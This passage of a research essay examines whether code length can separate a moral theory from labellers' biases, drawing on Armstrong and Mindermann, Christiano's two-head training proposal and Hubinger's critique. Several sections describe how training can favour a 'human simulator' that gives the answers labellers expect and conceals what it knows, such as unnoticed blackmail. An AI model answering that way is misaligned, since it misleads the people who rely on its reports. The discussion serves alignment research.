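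Some researchers try to avoid faulty labels by getting a model to apply a concept it already has. This works only if the intended concept is the one that stands out to the model. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun. When they asked a model which of two poems was better, their method did no better than guessing, because nothing about poetic quality points to the sun. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that no method they tried was reliable when some other feature stood out more than truth, or when some questions had no well-defined answer. What people would say about a moral case is likely to stand out more than what T implies, and some moral questions may well have no well-defined answer.

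Moral labels that agree with T may cluster by labeller, which could help T and which most of these experiments lack. In Krestnikov's corpora, one correct solution was no sign that the next would be correct. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. The model learned to separate true from false because doing so helped it predict what came next. Moral labels could have a similar structure if some labellers follow T closely and others don't. A network that knew who had given each label could then predict better by working out T's verdict and tracking who tends to follow it.

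The biggest difference is the learner's prior knowledge. Krestnikov's models started with none, so they had to learn both the correct and the false rules from the corpus. By the time a language model trains on moral labels, it has already learned from moral philosophy and a vast record of how people judge. We can therefore learn something from the mathematics experiments about how networks treat predictable and unpredictable errors, but very little about L(T|W) and L(P|W), the lengths of a theory and a psychology for a learner that already knows a great deal about people.

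## Can code length tell a theory with biases from a psychology that predicts the same labels?

With enough labels, a learner can discover that people's mismatches with T follow a pattern. Identifying that pattern as a mistake is a separate problem, which arises even in everyday choices such as what to buy.

In a well-known experiment, American students considered buying a product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then said what they would pay. The digits have no bearing on what the product is worth, yet students with higher digits offered more, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

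Imagine a simplified buyer who values a keyboard at $25 and bids that amount, give or take random noise with a standard deviation of $5. After hearing a number s, the buyer bids

¾ × 25 + ¼ × s + noise

A buyer who hears 80 therefore bids about $39. The shortest explanation of such bids is that the keyboard is worth $25 to the buyer and the rest is noise. This soon stops fitting the bids, because if s is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99, they average about $31 and vary too widely. Even if Alice adjusts the average and spread to match the bids, a code that ignores s uses about 0.81 bits more per bid than one that includes it. If the effect of s takes 20 bits to state, including it shortens the message after about 25 bids.

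Two explanations of the bid include s, the number the buyer hears. The keyboard may be worth $25 to the buyer, with the number biasing the bid. Or hearing a high number may make the buyer value the keyboard more, and the buyer bids that value without bias. Both use the same formula, which takes about as many bits to state whether it describes the buyer's mistakes or the buyer's values. They also predict the same bid for every s, so no number of bids can distinguish them.

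Alice could break the tie by counting each bit that describes values as more than one bit. That would favour the anchoring explanation, but it would also misdescribe people whose values really are complicated, as many people's tastes in food and music are.

The clause about killing in the surgeon's case can also go in either T or B with almost no difference in code length.

### Bias, principle or strategy?

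Researchers have classified people's leniency towards harmful omissions in several ways. *Nonconsequentialist decisions* (Baron, 1994) treats it as a bias that arises when people learn rules that lead to good results in some cases and then apply them in cases where they don't. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) cite the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who argues that the difference between acts and omissions is hard to define, and that the definitions that work have no apparent moral relevance. *Doing, Allowing, Framing* (Colombo, 2024) asks whether the opposing principle, that doing harm is worse than allowing it, can survive the evidence that people's intuitions about it are unstable.

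*The Omission Strategy* argues for a third view, that people choose omissions as a strategy to avoid condemnation and not because of a bias. In its experiment, one participant could take money from another, and in some versions a third person could punish the taker by reducing their payment. People chose to take by omission more often when punishment was possible.

The experiment is evidence against a simple bias that operates regardless of who is watching. But it only helps explain why people choose omissions. Both a utilitarian and someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die can accept that people also try to avoid blame.

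### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the problem is. They imagine an observer trying to infer a person's values from their behaviour. The person's behaviour, π, is a rule that gives an action for every situation. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. A planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π. To set aside the problem of limited data, they assume that the observer already knows π completely.

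Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every behaviour, given some planner. This holds because, for any reward function R, a planner can ignore R and always output the observed policy π. An observer therefore can't rule out any values without assuming something about how the person plans. They compare this with Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is.

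This matters for a machine that tries to give people what they value. Its regret is how far its results fall short of the best possible, as measured by the person's reward function. Whatever the machine does, some reward function consistent with the evidence makes its regret at least half the largest possible.

Results of this kind usually disappear once the observer prefers simpler hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure each pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. They then describe three "degenerate" pairs:

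- The person values nothing, and the planner outputs π regardless.
- The person values doing exactly what π prescribes, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- The person disvalues doing what π prescribes, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

All three degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the shortest compatible pair. One short instruction applies the shortest pair's planner to its reward function, which gives π, and a few more turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. Each is therefore longer than the shortest pair by at most a small constant, in any language that can state those instructions briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could rig a language so that the intended pair is the single digit 0. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

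Reversing the signs creates another rival. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Describing a person with sensible values and ordinary biases takes about as many bits as describing a person with exactly opposite values who acts against them, because the second description only adds two minus signs, which take a few bits.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a natural example of opposite values leading to the same action. Alice, here a poker player, has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. One could tell which by inspecting the procedure in her head, but only if one already knew which parts of it represented the cards and which represented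 Bob's manner.

The intended pair, meaning one that fits human judgements about when people are irrational, has rivals of similar or shorter length. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that it is distinctly longer than the degenerate pairs. They don't prove this, and call their arguments mostly qualitative. One is that the intended pair has to specify how biased a person is in every situation, including why anchoring seems to affect bids for chocolate more than bids for wine. Another is that judgements of irrationality vary between cultures and individuals, and can change when a person hears a good argument, so any particular split between values and bias contains information about whoever made it. They also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive this split.

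Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as rational, which can't be learned from observing behaviour. They infer that people must already share such assumptions, because people often agree about one another's mistakes.

### From behaviour to labels

The argument carries over to moral labels if T takes the place of the reward function and B takes the place of the planner. For any moral theory whatever, some account of bias turns its verdicts into the labels people give. The degenerate pairs also have moral versions:

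| Moral theory | Account of bias | Labels that count as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Every act is permissible | People judge as P predicts | Every "wrong" |
| An act is wrong if and only if people call it wrong | None | None |
| An act is wrong if and only if people call it permissible | People always report the opposite of the truth | All of them |

Each row in the table takes L(P) plus a few bits, because B can always be an instruction to ignore the theory and use P, and the theories here add almost nothing to P's length.

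Labels have one advantage over actions. An observer has to guess what an action was for, but a labeller who writes "wrong" is trying to state what a moral theory is about. So it is reasonable to assume that labels are right more often than not, much as Zhu and Srebro excluded rules that disagree with more than half the labels. This assumption takes very few bits to encode and rules out the theory that people always report the opposite of the truth. If labellers wrote "wrong" more than half the time, it also rules out the theory that everything is permitted.

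But the same assumption can't favour T over a theory that fits the labels better. T matches 18 of the 20 labels in the running example. A theory that adds a duty not to kill by one's own act matches all 20, and so does the theory that an act is wrong whenever people call it wrong. The more weight Alice gives to agreement with the labels, the more of people's biases her theory will contain. To prefer T, she would have to assume that people are right in about 90 per cent of cases, and that those are the cases where T agrees with them.

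Excluding theories that mention people's opinions doesn't help much either, because Alice could copy the clauses of P into the theory without saying where they came from. "An act is wrong if it fails to maximise welfare or if it kills someone" is an ordinary moral claim, even if it began as a description of labellers.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result about regret has no direct counterpart for a system that only predicts labels, but it applies once a system acts on the theory it has learned. If such a system wrongly treats the clause about killing as a bias, it will approve of surgeons who kill patients for their organs. If it wrongly treats the clause as a duty, it will let five people die when it should have saved them.

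### Could the intended split be the shortest anyway?

One critic accepts the theorems but rejects the conjecture. Each degenerate pair contains a complete description of the person's behaviour, and the shortest such description may be the intended pair. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the intended one, because they contain it and add something. On this view human values and biases can be very complicated, because any description of human behaviour will be complicated and the intended pair only has to be shorter than the others.

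Using the earlier figures, suppose T+B takes 800 bits and is the shortest way to generate the labels. The degenerate theory, that an act is wrong whenever people call it wrong, has to specify what people call wrong, so it takes the same 800 bits plus, say, five more. T+B is then shorter, as the critic says it could be, but a five-bit difference corresponds to odds of only 32 to 1, and a small change of language could reverse it. If instead a 400-bit moral grammar generates the same labels, the degenerate theory takes about 405 bits, which is about 395 bits fewer than T+B.

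The critic also objects that the same argument would imply that simplicity is useless in physics, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and this division has degenerate versions too, such as a single law that lists everything that happens, with no initial conditions.

Other commenters replied that physicists mostly want predictions, which any pair that generates the right events will supply. The division matters more when a system is meant to outperform the people it learns from, because it then has to identify which parts of their behaviour to drop. The critic answered that physicists also need the division to work out what would have happened under different conditions. For moral labels, at least, a human simulator needs only the predictions, but a system meant to correct human errors also needs the division.

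Armstrong's main answer, given in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, is that a person's values and biases together contain more information than the person's behaviour does, so something has to supply the rest. In the exchange with the critic, Armstrong compares this to two compressed files. One unpacks into a picture, and the other into the same picture plus a second, complicated one. The second file must be larger unless there is some easy way to derive the second picture from the first. The first picture stands for the behaviour, and the second for a complete record of how biased each part of it is.

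The critic replied that this assumes the point at issue, because the shortest description of the behaviour might already generate the record of biases. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but thought it less likely because nobody has found a simple way to do it.

### How much extra information does the split take?

For labels, the extra information is which of them are errors. Suppose Bob has P, so he can predict the label people would give in any case, apart from noise. If Alice also tells him which of those labels are errors, he can reverse them and recover all of T's verdicts. If she tells him T instead, he can find all the errors by comparing its verdicts with the labels. Specifying the errors therefore takes L(T|P) bits, the length of T for someone who already has P.

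The information needed to choose between explanations that predict the same labels can be very small. *Toy model of preference bias and extra information* describes a bidder who offers €40 for milk chocolate and €30 for dark. The bidder offers €10 more if the auctioneer has just mentioned 60, and €10 less if the auctioneer has just mentioned 0. This €10 change may be anchoring, or the bidder may enjoy naming a price close to a number just heard. There are three possible explanations for the higher bid on milk chocolate. The bidder may prefer it, may prefer dark but be biased by hearing the auctioneer call one "sweet" and the other "sour", or may prefer dark but find that those words really change how enjoyable the chocolate is. Together, these explanations make six combinations that predict the same bids, and choosing one takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

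The six biases in the earlier example work the same way. If P consists of T and six further clauses, each clause could be a bias or a part of the true theory. That gives 64 possible splits, and Alice needs six bits to specify one. If P is a moral grammar that contains no comparison of total welfare, she has to state T almost from scratch, which takes up to 500 bits.

This weakens both sides of the dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the intended split is much longer may be false for labels, since six bits is a negligible addition to 800. But no number of labels would provide any information about those six bits. A short psychology may well have separate parts, and one of them may compute welfare, but its length doesn't identify that part as the theory and the others as biases.

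In the running example, T+B labels an act "wrong" if it fails to maximise welfare or if it kills by acting. Alice could just as well take the second clause as her moral theory, so that only killing by one's own act is wrong. The bias would then be that people also condemn acts that fail to maximise welfare. This pair uses the same two clauses and generates the same labels, because the order of clauses joined by "or" doesn't matter. If this theory is right, people judge the surgeon correctly but are wrong to condemn the passer-by who lets a child drown to keep a suit dry.

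Almost everyone will reject that description on moral grounds, because they are sure the passer-by acts wrongly, and not because it takes more bits.

### What further data can separate

More varied cases can still separate patterns that look alike in a small set of labels. Someone who condemns the surgeon may accept a rule against killing or may dislike intervening. The CNI model, which *Beyond Trolleyology* describes, separates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). It uses four versions of each dilemma, in which acting does either more good than harm or more harm than good, and a norm either forbids or requires the act. People who care only about consequences will act whenever that does more good than harm. People who only follow norms will act when a norm requires it, and people who only prefer inaction will refuse to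 act in all four versions.

*Consequences, norms, and inaction* criticises the model, partly because its conclusions can depend on the order in which it applies its two main processes. Suppose consequences decide 30 per cent of answers, norms decide 35 per cent, and a preference for acting or not acting decides the rest. If the model applies consequences first, it puts sensitivity to consequences at 30 per cent and sensitivity to norms at 50 per cent, because norms decide half of the remaining answers. If it applies norms first, the figures are 35 per cent for norms and 46 per cent for consequences. Both versions predict the same answers, but people seem to care more about norms in the first and more about consequences in the second. The critics say that the order hasn't affected the conclusions of most studies so far. They also warn that some participants may interpret the dilemmas differently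 from the experimenters, and that even a minority could change the results.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result about people who learn by trial and error. Suppose a user recognises 90 per cent of successes but also mistakes 30 per cent of failures for successes. An option that succeeds half the time will seem to this user to succeed 60 per cent of the time. The user will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and an observer who sees only their choices can only guess which user is which.

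Confirmation bias, in which people discount bad news about options they already favour, is easier to detect if the observer can intervene. Biechy and colleagues have the observer make a favoured option fail many times in a row. A biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased one would have given it up. But each option in their model has a real success rate, and bias is defined as misperceiving that rate. Moral labels don't come with such a standard, so an intervention could show that a judgement resists new information, but not that it is wrong.

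Other recent work makes the inference possible by assuming part of the answer. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of tennis, where one can assume that a server wants to win. Given that assumption and some restrictions on the form of the server's beliefs, one can infer those beliefs from the server's choices. Without restrictions on the rewards, the choices are compatible with a family of reward functions. Similarly, someone who assumes T in advance can infer the biases from the labels, but has not inferred T from them.

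Stronger assumptions about how people choose also allow stronger conclusions about what they prefer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that an observer who assumes only that a person's choices improve enough over time can in general learn no more than the person's favourite action in each situation. To learn how the person ranks the other actions, the observer needs something like the assumption that people choose better options more often, at a rate that depends on how much better they are. The paper notes that this assumption is unrealistic, because people would have to estimate the value of every option perfectly.

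*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies an assumption of this kind to training language models on human preferences. It models labellers using a number, β, that controls how consistently they choose the better of two answers. Most systems use one value of β for all labels. The paper instead lowers β where cognitive biases are likely to distort judgement, so that those labels count for less. Someone has to decide beforehand where such distortion is likely. If a developer lowered β for every case about killing, the system would learn less from people's objections to the surgeon, which would be right only if those objections were a bias.

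For some patterns, the necessary assumption is uncontroversial. Almost no moral theory makes what is right depend on wording, so Alice can put the effect of wording in B without taking sides between utilitarians and Kantians. The assumption that wording is irrelevant takes few bits and settles many cases. Alice has no such shared assumption for deciding where to put the clause about killing. Two systems could use the same clauses and predict every label equally well, yet give the surgeon opposite advice because one stored the clause about killing as a duty and the other stored it as a bias.

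## What extra labels or training could favour the theory?

Labels alone can't determine whether the clause about killing is a duty or a bias, but a developer can change a system's training method and its labels. In 2021, some months before *Eliciting latent knowledge* appeared, Paul Christiano used a calculation in bits to explain why training might produce a human simulator instead of a system that answers honestly. He also proposed a remedy, which he called unfinished.

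Christiano's example is a model that watches several days of video and then answers questions such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. It is trained on answers written by people. The two candidates, a direct translator and a human simulator, contain the same world model, which takes perhaps a trillion bits. The translator also needs rules for expressing the contents of the world model in ordinary language, which Christiano supposes take 10,000 bits. The simulator needs only 1,000 extra bits, because the world model already includes people who speak the language and it only has to find the answers they would write. The simulator is therefore 9,000 bits shorter, so a learner that favours short descriptions will select it. If someone is blackmailing Alice and the labellers wouldn't notice, the simulator will answer as if nothing were wrong.

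Every human mistake in the labels also favours the simulator, so if people keep making mistakes and nobody corrects them, it will eventually have the shorter total description, whatever the initial difference in length. For example, if the translator somehow started with a 1,000-bit lead and assigned errors a probability of 1 in 100, each error would add 6.6 bits more to its total than to the simulator's, and about 150 errors would use up the lead.

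### Making the translator pay for itself

To address the difference in length, Christiano proposes training one model with two outputs, or heads. One head translates, the other simulates people, and they share a world model. The learner first specifies both heads and half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. The learner then fills in the other half, considering only versions in which the two heads agree on a set of clean questions, which people are sure to answer correctly.

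This restriction saves bits because most of the people that a world model could contain would answer the clean questions wrongly or meaninglessly. The learner can use the translator to rule them out. If only a share 2^(−s) of the possible versions passes the test, picking out one of those takes s fewer bits than picking it out from all of them. Christiano supposes that a randomly chosen person would use language correctly about as rarely as a randomly chosen set of translation rules would, which is once in 2^10,000. The saving is then 10,000 bits, and the total is

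(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

which equals the simulator's total. The translation rules have paid for themselves by shortening the description of people.

The method can remove the translator's disadvantage, but it can't put the translator ahead. The possible people include some who have the translator's own rules built in, and describing those people takes about 10,000 bits. The share that passes the test therefore can't be much smaller than 2^(−10,000), and the saving can't be much larger than 10,000 bits. Christiano makes the same point by noting that a learner could always get the heads to agree by copying one into the other.

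### Correcting some of the labels

To favour the translator, Christiano adds a more careful labelling process. The simple process has one person answer each question, while the careful one has people compare camera footage, several witnesses' accounts and computer records, perhaps with help from AI systems. The clean set contains only questions that the simple process gets right. A larger set adds perhaps a tenth as many again, all questions on which the careful process has caught an error by the simple one. The two heads must agree on the clean set, and the head that gives the system's answers must also fit the larger set.

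A head that predicts the simple process fails on the corrected labels, but one that predicts the careful process does not. Christiano supposes that predicting the careful process takes 2,000 bits, because it involves AI systems as large as the learner, which the learner can't easily simulate. The possible pairs then compare as follows:

| Head that gives the answers | Other head | Bits beyond N |
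|---|---|---|
| Translator | Predicts simple labels | 1,000 |
| Translator | Predicts careful labels | 2,000 |
| Translator | Translator | 10,000 |
| Predicts careful labels | Predicts careful labels | 2,000 |
| Predicts careful labels | Translator | 2,000 |
| Predicts careful labels | Predicts simple labels | over 1,000, if their agreement saves under 1,000 |
| Predicts simple labels | Any | Doesn't fit the corrected labels |

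The pair in the top row is the shortest, and its answers come from the translator. It is at most 1,000 bits shorter than a model that only predicts careful labels, so the translator has to offset more than 9,000 of its own 10,000 bits for the pair to remain shorter. Christiano acknowledged that these assumptions were optimistic.

The careful process will miss some errors too. If a chair is hidden from view, both processes may undercount the chairs in a room. Christiano argues that such a label does no harm when the model has no information about the chair either, so he aims for labels with no errors that the model could detect.

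### How the proposal could fail

Hubinger (2021) worked on the proposal with Christiano and then examined it in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. The worst problem he found in the original version is that the agreement test can save bits for other models too. A learner could make its two heads agree only when one part of each video correctly predicts the rest. Few world models pass that test, so the learner saves many bits on its world model, including its account of how people talk. A translator could add the same test to its own agreement test, but it can't save the same bits twice, so its rules no longer save as many bits as they take to specify.

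Hubinger tried to fix this by checking that the heads agree on every possible input instead of only on the training data. People can't answer every possible question correctly, so the check has to skip those they wouldn't understand. The learner can then fill in people who understand nothing, whom Hubinger calls "humans with rocks for brains", and the check skips every question. Passing it adds nothing to the description length, so the translator again doesn't shorten the description. In a related failure, the learner fills in people who never get into complicated situations. For example, if nobody ever chooses to live for a million years, the learner needn't work out what such a person would say.

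Some difficulties depend on what counts as simple for a neural network. Christiano's calculation assumes that the learner can divide its description between the two stages without a penalty, but in a real network an uneven division might carry one.

Hubinger also doubts that the translator needs help in every case. A world model that includes people must already contain a lot of information about language, which the translator might reuse. But if the model of people includes their biases, the simplest way to reuse that information is to copy the biases too. A system that learned the meaning of "wrong" from its model of biased people could end up with their biases in its moral theory.

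In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues considered penalising long descriptions. This might favour the translator, because a simulator has to describe how people reason while a translator only has to match people's concepts to the machine's. But the translator gets longer as the machine's concepts move further from ours, and the simulator doesn't. If the machine represents the world as atoms, the rules for finding a person among them could take more bits than a description of what people believe.

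Another option is to use the translator's rules to help describe the prediction model, an idea that *Understanding the two head strategy for teaching ML* compares to Christiano's two heads. The translator gains little from this if the prediction model is already short, as it could be if a few physical laws govern all its atoms. It gains nothing on the part of the model that describes people, because a simulator is just as good at describing how people answer.

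The Alignment Research Center received prize entries that proposed compressing the machine's knowledge until it contained only enough to answer a set of questions. The shortest record might come from running a human simulator and storing its answers, which would keep people's errors and discard whatever people don't understand. The Center wasn't sure that a real system could do this efficiently. Other entries proposed starting with a weak prediction model, for which honest translation might be the simplest option, and making only small changes to the translator as the model improved. This could fail when the model acquires a completely new way of predicting, because the translator would then need a new set of rules and simulating people might be the smaller change.

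### What changes when the labels are moral

None of these proposals was designed for moral labels, so applying them to T and P extends them, and the bit counts below are illustrations. The translator becomes a head that applies T to what the learner knows about a case, and the simulator becomes a head that predicts the label. T then reduces the total description length only if it shortens the description of how people judge by more than the length of T itself.

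Suppose T takes 500 bits and the clean set consists of cases like the poisoned dog, where hardly anyone disputes the label. If one possible psychology in 2^60 gives all the right answers, requiring agreement saves 60 bits and leaves T 440 bits short. Easy cases are likely to give a small saving, because a psychology with only a dislike of cruelty would pass many of them. Twenty clean labels can save only about 20 bits however hard the cases are, because a psychology that memorised the answers would pass. Recovering all 500 bits would take at least 500 clean labels, on cases varied enough that no psychology much shorter than T gets them all right.

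T therefore does best if people judge by something like it. If instead a 400-bit moral grammar that never compares welfare produces all the clean labels, the saving can't exceed 400 bits, because the grammar itself passes the test. T would then remain at least 100 bits behind.

A language model trained on moral philosophy may not need this help. In the earlier example, it could specify a utilitarian's verdicts and ordinary people's judgements in 20 bits each, so the outcome would depend on the labels in cases where the two differ. If both treat mismatches as one-in-a-hundred events, each label condemning the surgeon favours the simulator by 6.6 bits, and each label corrected to "permissible" favours T by the same amount. A handful of corrections therefore can't outweigh thousands of uncorrected labels on similar cases.

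The learner can also use corrections to model the people who made them. Suppose a 50-bit clause describes which labels the reviewers change. Eight corrections would be enough for the clause to save more than 50 bits, and the resulting 70-bit model of the reviewers would fit the corrected labels as well as T does. A 20-bit T would still be favoured, but a 500-bit T would be favoured only if it saved more than 450 bits in the description of people.

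Deciding which labels to correct is the bigger difficulty. Station records can show whether Alice took the train, but no record shows whether the surgeon acted wrongly. The reviewers use their own moral theory to decide which labels to change, so their corrections supply the normative assumption that the labels lacked.

### Varying or hiding the wording

For biases that nearly everyone rejects, researchers can improve the labels without choosing between theories. Suppose that every case of killing describes the people who die and every case of letting die describes the people who survive, and that people label the first kind "wrong" 60 per cent of the time and the second kind 40 per cent. A clause about killing and a clause about wording then predict the labels equally well. If researchers assign the wording at random and the difference follows the wording, the clause about wording saves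 about 58 bits over 2,000 labels and the clause about killing saves none. This favours storing the effect as a response to wording, which a developer can later remove.

Researchers can instead hide the wording from the learner. For instance, they can choose at random which labellers see a victim's name, then train the system on descriptions without names. The mismatches then look like even noise, as they did when Alice shuffled the labels, and P never overtakes T. This favours T without changing any labels, but it works only for details that researchers can remove without changing the case morally, unlike the killing in the surgeon's case.

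### Recording who gave each label

Knowing who gave each label can help P, but it can also give the learner a reason to represent T if some labellers follow it. Suppose a psychology predicts 90 of 100 labellers perfectly. The other ten always follow T, and their labels differ from the psychology's predictions in one case in ten, with no pattern that the psychology can use. Without T, each of their labels takes 0.469 bits on average. Stating T takes 500 bits but removes the need for these bits, so including T shortens the total description after about 1,070 labels from those ten people, or 10,700 labels in total. If the data don't show who gave each label, this takes about 14,800 labels in total.

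A developer could then ask the system to judge as those ten people would. The system would use T, but only because the developer chose those ten as the labellers to follow.

Some entries for the Alignment Research Center's prize used a similar idea, tagging each answer with how careful the evaluator had been. The entrants hoped that a system trained on several levels of care would learn what a perfectly careful evaluator would say. The Center objected that the system might learn what the labelling process produces at each level. For a level no evaluator had reached, it might predict whatever would appear in the data if someone had entered that tag by accident.

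### Asking for judgements after reflection

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose training a system to predict what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. They describe a transplant surgeon whom the hospital wakes at three in the morning and who has minutes to choose which patient will receive a kidney. The system would give the surgeon a prediction of what he or she would say when rested and well informed.

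Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would first ask people which features of patients should and shouldn't count, then have them choose between patients when those features favour different choices. To measure the effect of ignorance, they would give participants no information, some, a moderate amount or a lot. To measure confusion, they would describe patients by three, six or nine features and look for judgements that change with the number. To address the effects of order and wording, the system would predict what people would say after seeing both versions. They had not tested all of these steps, and they admit that confusion can be hard to distinguish from a reasonable response to context.

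Whether reflection favours T depends on which way it moves people. In the earlier example with a crossover at 6,300 labels, 42 per cent of the labels in cases that triggered a reaction were mismatches. If reflection cut that figure to 12 per cent, the saving per label would fall to 0.023 bits and the crossover would rise to about 43,000 labels. If reflection convinced more people that the surgeon acts wrongly, raising the figure to 70 per cent, the crossover would fall to about 3,000.

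Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg judge people by standards that most people already accept, since almost everyone agrees that ignorance and prejudice distort moral judgement. Those standards don't settle the surgeon's case, because an informed, rational and impartial person could still believe that killing is worse than letting die. Reflection may not remove even the biases that everyone rejects, such as order effects, which persisted among philosophers.

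### Leaving contested cases out

A developer could also train only on labels that nobody seriously disputes. Christiano would count an answer as worse only when the evaluators are confident that another is better. Christiano and colleagues add that an AI critic could point out reasons for doubt, and that researchers could recheck or drop the few labels that most influence what the system learns. Surveys like Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's could help find disputed features. Most participants agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth shouldn't affect who gets a kidney, but they disagreed about mental health, criminal records and the number of dependants.

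A developer can't find every contested case by looking for disputes among labellers, though. If nearly everyone condemns the surgeon, the developer needs a list of cases on which moral theories disagree to find that case, and has to decide which theories to include.

Leaving out the surgeon and the bystander would reduce the running example to 18 labels, all of which agree with T. P also predicts all 18, so it would lose its advantage in fit and the shorter hypothesis would win. A T of 500 bits would beat a P of 1,500, but it would lose to a 400-bit moral grammar or a 20-bit pointer to what people say. The system's advice to the surgeon would then depend on which hypothesis was shorter, because none of its training labels would bear on the surgeon's case.

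A commenter under Hubinger's post doubted that training on answers we are confident in would carry over to questions of value. Physical laws connect easy factual questions to hard ones, so a system that can count the chairs in one room has learned something about rooms it hasn't seen, but the commenter saw no similar constraint linking the value judgements we are sure of to those we aren't. Hubinger was more optimistic that a system that had really learned to answer honestly would keep doing so on open questions, but thought it would be hard to confirm that it had learned this.

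## Would a shorter code be evidence that the theory is true?

If T and a short account of bias gave the shortest description of millions of moral labels, that would be a fact about people's judgements. Some philosophers would also count it in favour of T, because they think we should choose moral principles much as a scientist fits a curve to scattered measurements.

### Fitting principles to intuitions

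Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, treats moral intuitions about particular cases as data points and a set of principles as the curve fitted to them. An error process describes how intuitions stray from the moral truth. He uses Bayes' theorem to compare combinations of principles and error process, so his method and MDL select the same principles if each hypothesis has prior probability 2^(−L(H)). But Hanson takes the best-fitting principles as an estimate of the moral truth, whereas in MDL they serve only to shorten the code for the labels.

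Hanson argues that the more error we expect in our intuitions, the simpler our principles should be, because large errors make it hard to tell a real pattern from noise. In the earlier example, where one label in ten was a mismatch, a 17-bit clause was worth adding to T if it removed at least six mismatches. When three labels in ten are mismatches, removing one saves only 1.2 bits, so the clause has to remove at least 14. At four in ten, it has to remove at least 30.

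In the blog post *Minimal Morality*, Hanson considers what would be left of morality if we expected very large errors in our intuitions. He thinks we should then keep only the simplest pattern in them, that it is usually good for people to get what they want if nobody else cares. For example, someone who has dropped a pencil may pick it up, and someone bored by a magazine article may skip to the next. He thinks this pattern leads to something close to preference utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by how well they satisfy everyone's preferences. A reader objected that picking up a pencil isn't a moral matter. The examples also don't help with the surgeon case, because the patient and the other five all want to live.

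Like Grünwald's defence of MDL, the curve-fitting argument doesn't require the truth to be simple. It also gets weaker as labels accumulate, so it gives someone with a few dozen intuitions a better reason than someone with a million labels to ignore a possible duty not to kill.

### When more labels don't help

Beckstead (2013) adopts Hanson's method and insists that it is more than an analogy because intuitions really are data. He also warns about errors with a common cause, using the example of a compass. Its needle strays up to 90 degrees to either side of north, equally often each way, so anyone who watches it long enough can work out where north is. Suppose that someone then takes one reading and resets the compass so that the needle strays around that direction instead. More readings will now pin down the wrong direction more and more precisely.

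Moral labels could have the same problem. Suppose 100 people condemn the surgeon, each with a 10 per cent chance of being mistaken. If their errors are independent, each label favours "the act is wrong" over "the act is permissible" by 3.17 bits, for a total of 317 bits. If a single shared reaction with a 10 per cent chance of being mistaken produced all 100 labels, they provide only 3.17 bits in total, or odds of nine to one.

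Beckstead therefore advises philosophers not to reject a good theory over a few counterexamples. Even if an intuition comes from a process that is right 60 per cent of the time, a theory that conflicts with it can be more than 40 per cent likely, provided the theory fits most of the other data and no comparable theory does. Inventing ten variations on the same counterexample adds little evidence against a theory, because the same error may affect them all. Counterexamples of several kinds count for much more.

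He makes an exception for some single cases. Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average welfare, implies that we could improve a hell by adding people who suffer slightly less than those already there. Its supporters never intended this, and almost everyone agrees that adding miserable lives is bad. The surgeon's case is different, since utilitarians have long known what their theory implies about it.

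Beckstead's evidence that people share moral errors comes partly from history. Many societies confidently accepted slavery, and Aristotle defended it. Beckstead also describes psychological experiments. In one, two programmes would each save 4,500 refugees from cholera, and participants preferred the one in a camp of 11,000 to the one in a camp of 250,000. Philosophers have also proved that some of their own most confident convictions contradict one another, so at least one in each such set must be false.

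None of this shows which labels to distrust in a new case. Alice needs only a mismatch rate to allow for evenly spread noise, but to allow for bias she has to specify where it occurs. If all she knows is that people are biased, she can't tell whether they are wrong to condemn the surgeon or wrong to condemn the passer-by who lets a child drown. She needs some independent evidence, just as the owner of the reset compass needs a landmark or a map.

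Hanson suggests that an intuition may be mistaken if its origin is arbitrary, so that people could easily have ended up with a different one, or if it favours ourselves or our group without our realising it. He argues that intuitions about health care show both signs. On his account, our ancestors cared for sick allies partly to demonstrate loyalty, and illness became an occasion for this largely because treatment was rarely needed but took a lot of resources. People now believe they pay for care to make others healthier, although Hanson thinks it has little effect on health. He would therefore take principles from areas where our intuitions are more reliable and apply them to medicine.

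Hanson bases these two signs on the opinions of six philosophers and doesn't defend them further. It is also unclear how the signs apply to the surgeon case. Hanson trusts intuitions that would probably evolve in most intelligent social creatures, and suggests "Keep your promises" as an example. A reluctance to kill members of one's own group seems at least as likely to evolve, so the test gives little reason to count that reluctance as a bias.

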